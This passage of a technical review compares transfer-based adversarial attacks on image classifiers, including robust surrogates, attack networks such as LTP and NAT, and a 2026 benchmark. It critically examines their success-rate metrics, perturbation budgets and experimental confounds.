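Robust surrogates did better against both groups, by 35 points on robust targets and six on ordinary ones. When robust convolutional networks were attacked using other robust convolutional networks, their accuracy fell to 9.02%. For robust transformers, Awad and colleagues give 11.95% in the text, but their full results contain only one such pair, ViT-Tiny attacking ViT-Base, with an accuracy of 6.90%. Whichever figure is right, one pair is weak evidence about transformers in general. Attacks between the two families were weaker, leaving robust transformers with 19.3% accuracy and robust convolutional networks with 23.8%.

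These low figures show a large difference between surrogates, because attacks from ordinary ones, also with a budget of 16/255, left the same targets with 48% accuracy. They don't mean that transferred attacks defeat adversarial training at the budget it was designed for. The robust networks had trained against changes of 2/255, an eighth of the attack's budget, and a direct 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 5/255 already reduces the eight robust targets to between 6% and 13% accuracy.

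The training recipes may also contribute. Awad and colleagues trained the robust versions themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones, so the robust surrogates and targets share more than robustness. They attribute the result to robust networks relying on meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on texture. Their evidence is a handful of maps showing which pixels influenced the classifier.

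Robust surrogates did better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets in 27 of 32 pairs. The exceptions include ordinary surrogates attacking larger members of their own family. For example, the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore gain nothing from a robust surrogate.

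The results fit fairly well with those of Springer and colleagues. A change of 2/255 in every colour value of an ImageNet picture has a Euclidean length of about 3, far beyond the slight robustness that worked best on ordinary convolutional targets. At that level, the benefit should be large against robust targets and smaller against ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different attacks and measured budgets differently.

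### A robust opponent in the game

In the game, the representative classifier f_c trains on attacked images and on PGD examples, so it probably becomes robust. If attacks transfer better from robust surrogates, that robustness alone could explain part of the attack network's success, whether or not the game's theory is right. This is an inference, since none of these papers tested the surrogates' robustness within the game, but it agrees with Bose and colleagues' finding that extra adversarial training of f_c made their attacks more effective.

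How much this explains depends on how robust f_c becomes. *Adversarial Example Games* allows CIFAR-10 perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.7. In Springer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a surrogate trained against perturbations of length 1 was less similar to ordinary networks than an undefended surrogate was, and its similarity to VGG-16 was 0.64. A fully robust f_c might therefore be a worse guide to ordinary targets. However, f_c starts untrained and changes throughout the game, so the attack network may learn from it at several levels of robustness.

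Bose and colleagues do not report an ablation with a fixed classifier. Such an ablation would test this inference if it also varied the classifier's robustness. One could train ResNet-18 classifiers at several budgets between 0 and 8/255, then choose the one whose accuracy under PGD is closest to that of the final f_c. If an attack network trained against this fixed classifier did as well on unseen targets as the one from the game, the robustness of f_c would be enough to explain the result.

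## How far learned attacks carry over to other architectures

Nakka and Alahi report that LTP, an attack network from the years after *Adversarial Example Games*, changes a Swin transformer's label on 17.9% of images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), reports a 94.1% success rate for LTP on a Swin transformer. Both teams attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but they used different budgets, different definitions of success and probably different surrogates. Most published transfer rates differ in at least one of these ways.

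### What a success rate counts

Suppose a target classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 480 of those. Of the 200 images it already had wrong, 130 keep their wrong label, 60 get a different wrong label and 10 become correct. These counts give four different rates for the same attack.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all attacked images | (480 + 190) / 1,000 | 67% |
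| Success on images the target had right | 480 / 800 | 60% |
| Fooling rate (any change of label) | (480 + 70) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Loss of accuracy | 80% − 33% | 47 points |

Wang and colleagues use the error rate, while Nakka and Alahi use the fooling rate. An attack that changes nothing has a fooling rate of zero, but its error rate equals the target's clean error rate.

This matters most for targets that make many errors even without an attack. On one target in the benchmark, an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, the one-step gradient attack has a success rate of 40.0%, the plain iterated attack 39.7% and LTP 41.1%. The robust ImageNet targets in *Defense That Attacks* got about 36% of clean images wrong, so most of these successes are probably errors that the classifier makes without any attack.

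The budget also has a large effect. Nakka and Alahi allow changes of 10 brightness steps out of 255, Wang and colleagues 16, and Bose and colleagues about 8 on CIFAR-10. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, doubling the budget doubles the rise in loss. An attack's success rate at 16/255 is therefore a poor guide to its success rate at 8/255.

Targets also differ in how closely they resemble the surrogate. The closest has the same architecture with different weights, followed by a related architecture such as a deeper ResNet, then another convolutional design, and finally a transformer. Some networks fall between the last two groups, such as Visformer, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention layers, which let distant patches of the image influence each other. Wang and colleagues classify Visformer as a transformer, while Nakka and Alahi classify it as a hybrid. In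 the benchmark, LTP's success rate is 98.4% on Visformer and 53.5% on ViT, a standard transformer. Leaving Visformer out lowers LTP's average on the benchmark's transformers from 78.9% to 72.4%.

### Attack networks with a frozen surrogate

Most attack networks since 2019 have kept the basic design of earlier ones but changed the loss. The surrogate's weights stay frozen during training, so no classifier adapts to the attack.

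Naseer and colleagues' cross-domain attack, CDA, compares the surrogate's scores on the attacked image x′ with those on the clean image x. Writing s for the scores before they become probabilities, the attack network maximises the cross-entropy of s(x′) − s(x) for the correct label. (Nakka and Alahi print the subtraction the other way round, which would reward raising the correct label's score.)

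One advantage of this loss is that the network gets a useful gradient even from images that the surrogate labels confidently. Suppose there are only two labels, and the clean scores are 8 for the correct one and 2 for the wrong one. The surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.9975, so the ordinary loss has a slope of only 0.0025 with respect to that label's score. This loss uses score differences, which are both zero before the attack changes anything, so the probability is one half and the slope is 0.5.

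CDA can also train on paintings or cartoons and then attack photographs, which suits an attacker without data similar to the target's.

LTP and another attack, BIA, use h(x), the output of a layer in the middle of the surrogate, instead of its final output. LTP maximises the squared distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖², and BIA minimises the cosine between h(x′) and h(x). Neither loss contains the correct label. The hope is that intermediate features, such as textures, are more similar across classifiers than the last steps that turn features into labels.

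Both attacks produce nearly the same pattern for every image. Nakka and Alahi traced this to a small number of channels, the separate feature maps in a convolutional layer. LTP attacked a layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels but left about 424 of them largely unaffected. It strongly disrupted one channel and moderately disrupted a handful of others. The eight most disrupted channels all respond to circular textures, and the attack covers every picture with such a texture.

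LTP's loss encourages this repetition because it squares the change in each channel. Shifting one channel by 10 adds 100 to the squared distance, while shifting ten channels by 1 each adds only 10. A texture that strongly activates one channel does so on almost any picture, so the attack network gains little by adapting the texture to the picture. Squaring cannot be the whole explanation, though, because BIA's cosine loss leads to similar repetition.

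Nakka and Alahi's attack, NAT, trains a separate attack network for each channel j to maximise ‖hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(x)‖². Training all 512 networks in full would take a lot of compute, so they first trained each for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet (128 hours in total). They then ranked the networks by how well they fooled a second classifier, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40. The table gives average fooling rates for attacks prepared on VGG-16. GAP is the attack network of Poursaeed and colleagues, and the NAT row uses only the top-ranked network.

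| Attack | 16 convolutional targets | 18 hybrid or efficient targets | 7 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 27.2% | 16.0% |
| CDA | 60.9% | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 32.7% | 18.9% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| NAT | 84.0% | 53.6% | 25.0% |

Of the four older attacks, LTP does best against convolutional targets and worst against transformers. A circular texture that disrupts VGG-16 apparently disrupts many other convolutional networks but does little to a transformer. NAT does better on average in every group, but BIA beats it on both standard ViT models.

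Ranking attacks on DenseNet-121 gives NAT an advantage, because this second classifier is used to discard attacks that fit only the first. DenseNet-121 is also one of the 16 convolutional targets, but leaving it out lowers NAT's average by only about half a point. When an attacker can try ten of the attack networks on each image, the fooling rate on transformers rises to 44.9%. An image counts as fooled if any attempt works, so the attacker needs the target's outputs and is no longer in the no-box setting.

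Attacking a middle layer helped more when the targets had learned a different task. Nakka and Alahi tested attack networks trained on ImageNet against nine classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars, whose average accuracy on clean images was 90.8%. GAP and CDA lowered it to about 70%, LTP and BIA to about 50%, and NAT to 40.9%. All nine targets used ResNets or closely related architectures, so the experiment tests a change of data much more than a change of architecture.

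### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested attack networks and related generative methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They found CDA (which they call CDTP) and LTP the most successful on ordinary convolutional targets. Of the other methods, ADA is designed to vary its perturbations, GE-AdvGAN alters the gradients used to train an AdvGAN-style network, and FAP concentrates on particular spatial frequencies. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and favours perturbations that are hard to see. DSVA trains its network against the internal features of two transformers that learned from unlabelled images.

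| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 99.2% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 44.6% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| ADA | 89.4% | 75.9% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 50.9% | 39.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 79.8% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| DiffAttack | 51.3% | 47.1% | 30.7% | 44.3% | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| FAP | 68.4% | 46.4% | 16.0% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 32.6% |
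| DSVA | 90.3% | 89.3% | 56.3% | 36.5% | 66.1% | 53.1% |

All seven attacks fool VGG-16 more often than they fool any of the four transformers. DSVA, which learned from transformers, is the only one to beat LTP on ViT, but it does much worse than LTP on PiT and Swin. Training against one transformer's features evidently does not guarantee success on another.

The table does not list the surrogates. The benchmark's default is ResNet-50, but ADA, GE-AdvGAN and DSVA all did 18 to 22 points better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so at least some of them may have used a different one. This uncertainty makes comparisons with other attacks in the benchmark less exact.

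Those comparisons are still worth making because the benchmark includes the searches that Bose and colleagues used in 2020. The next table averages results over the seven ordinary target classifiers other than ResNet-50. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. OPS combines random perturbations with many transformations of the image.

| Attack | Type | Average on seven ordinary targets | ViT alone |
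|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-invariant | Search | 31.1% | 15.3% |
| Momentum | Search | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| Skip-gradient | Search | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| Input diversity | Search | 50.9% | 27.5% |
| CDA | Attack network | 76.7% | 38.3% |
| MEF | Search | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| LTP | Attack network | 87.5% | 53.5% |
| OPS | Search | 96.5% | 90.6% |

CDA and LTP beat all four 2020 searches by at least 25 points, even though their surrogates stayed frozen. This result is relevant to the ablation that *Adversarial Example Games* lacks. If an attack network can gain this much without an opponent that learns, a large lead over those searches is weak evidence that the game caused the lead. The searches ran for only 10 steps here, compared with 100 in the earlier experiments, and the images are far larger, so these settings may explain part of the gap.

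By 2026, searches had matched or overtaken attack networks such as LTP. MEF roughly matches LTP on ordinary targets, and OPS beats it on average, with its largest gain on ViT. OPS's lead is greater on defended targets. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification, LTP has a success rate of 26.0% and OPS 88.9%. An attack network still takes less computation to apply to each new image, but its success rate is no longer a reason to prefer it.

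Wang and colleagues also warn that many papers have compared new attacks with weak ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, two later gradient searches, average 36.3% and 39.9% over all the benchmark's targets, below the 52.7% of an earlier search. Bose and colleagues compared their attack with ones that were strong in 2020, but its lead over those does not show that it would still lead now.

The benchmark also includes results for an alternative suggested by a reviewer of *Adversarial Example Games*, a search that attacks several trained classifiers at once. A momentum search on ResNet-50 alone succeeded on 14.5% of images against ViT and 28.1% against Swin. Attacking four convolutional networks together (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) raised these rates to 32.2% and 65.3%. LTP has higher success rates against both transformers.

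### An attacker made from a convex function

Among the newer methods, the closest to the game in *Adversarial Example Games* comes from Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. Their classifier learns in reply to the attack, but the attacker has no fixed budget. It pays for the distance it moves each image:

min_f max_T E[ℓ(f(T(x)), y) − κ‖T(x) − x‖²],

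where T is the attack and κ sets the price.

An optimal attacker provably pairs original images with attacked images so that no other pairing of the same images has a smaller total squared distance. For example, suppose one-pixel images at 0 and 1 move to 3 and 2. The squared distances are 9 and 1, for a total of 10. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 produces the same two attacked images with a total of 4 + 4 = 8, so the first map is not optimal. A map that no such reassignment can improve is called cyclically monotone, and every map of this kind comes from the slopes of a convex function.

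The attacker's network computes a single number, ψ(x), and the attacked image is the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels, T(x) = ∇ψ(x). Positive weights between the hidden layers and convex, non-decreasing activation functions keep ψ convex. Training starts with ψ close to ½‖x‖², whose gradient is x and which would therefore leave every image unchanged. The attacker takes 20 steps for each step of the classifier, the same as the maximum in *Adversarial Example Games*.

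The proof treats an image and its label as a single point, but the experiments keep labels fixed, and the parameter counts imply that the network takes only the 3,072 colour values as input. With fixed labels, an optimal attack has to be cyclically monotone only among images that share a label. For example, if 0.1 has one label and −0.1 the other, the most damaging attack may swap the two values. No convex ψ can produce that swap, because the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. Requiring a convex ψ could therefore exclude some strong attacks as well as wasteful ones.

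Training classifiers against the convex attacker did seem to help. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way had 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Accuracy was 44.3% after training against an ordinary network of matching depth and width, and 50.3% after training on PGD examples.

To test transfer, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained an attacker against one ResNet-18, R1, and applied its perturbations of 9,085 CIFAR-10 images to four other ResNet-18s and four ViTs. The networks within each family differed only in their training settings.

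| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Share of R1's errors that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (source) | 92.4% | 74.3% | 18.1 | – |
| R2 | 98.1% | 42.3% | 55.8 | 90.8% |
| R3 | 91.5% | 51.0% | 40.6 | 87.5% |
| R4 | 90.0% | 46.4% | 43.6 | 86.9% |
| R5 | 91.7% | 52.5% | 39.3 | 82.5% |
| ViT1 | 89.4% | 49.4% | 40.0 | 81.5% |
| ViT2 | 78.2% | 53.5% | 24.7 | 72.6% |
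| ViT3 | 82.3% | 54.4% | 28.0 | 75.5% |
| ViT4 | 92.4% | 57.3% | 35.1 | 78.7% |

R1 loses less accuracy than any of the targets, presumably because it trained against the attacker. An attacker who judged the attack by R1's errors would badly underestimate its effect on the targets, just as the loss of a hardened f_c can understate the damage to ordinary classifiers.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that transfer is much stronger within the ResNet family. The drop in accuracy supports this, averaging 44.8 points for the ResNets and 31.9 for the ViTs. The last column is harder to interpret because it includes images that the classifiers get wrong without an attack, which could account for up to 692 of R1's 2,336 errors. A target that errs on half of all attacked images would also share about half of R1's errors by chance. The ResNets share 87% of R1's errors on average and the ViTs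 77%, but chance would give about 52% and 46%. The excess over chance is 35 points for the ResNets and 31 for the ViTs, a much smaller difference than in the accuracy drop.

The wrong labels are better evidence that networks from the same architecture family make similar errors. When a ResNet and R1 both misclassified an image, their labels differed in 37% to 48% of cases, compared with 54% to 57% for a ViT and R1.

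The attacker is penalized for distance but has no per-pixel limit, so these rates are not comparable with those at 8/255 in *Adversarial Example Games*. There are also no transfer results for the ordinary attack network or for a search on R1. The experiment shows that an attack trained in a game can carry over to another architecture, but not whether the convex design or the classifier's responses during the game contributed.

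### Attacks through generative models

A search can also use a pretrained generative model to restrict its perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes each image with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, takes 150 gradient steps on the code, and decodes it into an image. Each step averages the surrogate's loss over four random resizings and crops, and every tenth step smooths the change to the code. Small changes to the code decode mostly into broad, smooth changes to the image, which Shaar and colleagues believe affect features that different architectures share.

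The latent attack, prepared on ResNet-50, succeeded on 71.3% of images against ViT, 91.1% against PiT, 92.1% against Visformer and 91.4% against Swin. All seven rival attacks in this experiment also appear in the 2026 benchmark, and their success rates on these four targets differ by at most 4.3 points between the two, so a rough comparison is reasonable. In that comparison, the latent attack is well ahead of LTP on ViT and PiT, slightly behind it on Visformer and Swin, and behind OPS on all four.

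The latent attack may have had a larger effective budget than its rivals. Only a penalty enforces its limit of 16/255, and the algorithm returns the decoded image without trimming changes that exceed the limit. The penalty is 10 times the average excess. If every colour value exceeded the limit by 8/255, the penalty would be about 0.31, which a slightly higher cross-entropy would offset. Without the actual pixel changes, one cannot tell how much of the attack's lead comes from the smoothness of its perturbations and how much from their size.

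With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the latent attack reached 93.7% on ViT, compared with 38.8% for the best rival. Shaar and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG-16 has simpler, more generic features, which would fit Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better from simpler surrogates. But this cannot fully explain the result, because BFA, a search that disrupts intermediate features, fell from 49.5% to 30.4% on ViT when VGG-16 replaced ResNet-50.

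JAD, the method in *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also works on an autoencoder's latent code, but replaces the search with a trained generator. The method first runs PGD and momentum attacks on a VGG network and a ViT, and computes a map for each network showing which parts of the image matter most to its answer. A weighted average of the two maps then guides the training of a diffusion model, which turns a clean image into an attacked one. Each map's weight is proportional to its average intensity, so maps averaging 0.3 and 0.1 would get weights of 75% and 25%.

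Li and colleagues report that their attack network, JAD, transfers better between convolutional networks and transformers than existing methods do. It is based on the hypothesis that both types of classifier are sensitive to some of the same parts of an image. This is a weaker similarity than having similar gradients, because two classifiers may both rely on a dog's ear but need opposite changes to its pixels before they make a mistake. Like some other attack networks, JAD uses frozen surrogates, so no classifier learns to resist it during training.

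### What the target's class is worth

An attacker who knows that the target is a transformer can prepare the attack on a transformer. The 2026 benchmark allows an estimate of how much this helps, because it includes searches that exploit the surrogate's internal structure. Excluding five that use their own surrogates, thirteen of these searches use ResNet-50 and nine use ViT. The table gives the median success rate of each group.

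| Target | ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 85.3% | 79.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Inception v3 | 56.5% | 59.1% |
| PiT | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Visformer | 48.5% | 66.9% |
| Swin | 47.4% | 71.0% |

Attacks learned on a ViT surrogate do 16 to 24 points better than those learned on ResNet-50 against the three transformers, and about as well against the three convolutional networks. Attacks also transfer better from ViT to ResNet-50, where the median attack succeeds on 51.6% of images, than from ResNet-50 to ViT, where it succeeds on 26.1%.

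If the target is equally likely to be any of the three convolutional networks or three transformers, an attacker who knows its type would succeed on about 68.8% of images by using ResNet-50 as the surrogate for convolutional networks and ViT for transformers. An attacker who doesn't know the type could always use ViT and succeed on about 67.4%, so knowing it adds only about 1.4 points. Always using ResNet-50 would succeed on only 59.0%, so choosing a good surrogate matters more than knowing the target's type.

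This calculation is rough because the two groups contain different methods, and researchers designed those in the second group specifically for transformers. The type of target might matter more at a budget smaller than 16/255. But with a stronger attack, there is even less to gain from knowing the target's type. OPS, prepared on ResNet-50, already succeeds on at least 90.6% of images against every ordinary target in the benchmark, so it could gain at most 9.4 percentage points.

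Knowing the target's exact architecture may help just as little. In Bose and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack network fooled ResNet-18 targets slightly more often after training with a DenseNet-121 than with another ResNet-18. Those attackers had the target's training data, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that such information can largely make up for not knowing the model.

In theory, adding a single very robust transformer to the class F could greatly lower the loss that the attacker can guarantee. The measured rates depend far less on the class because they describe ordinary targets.
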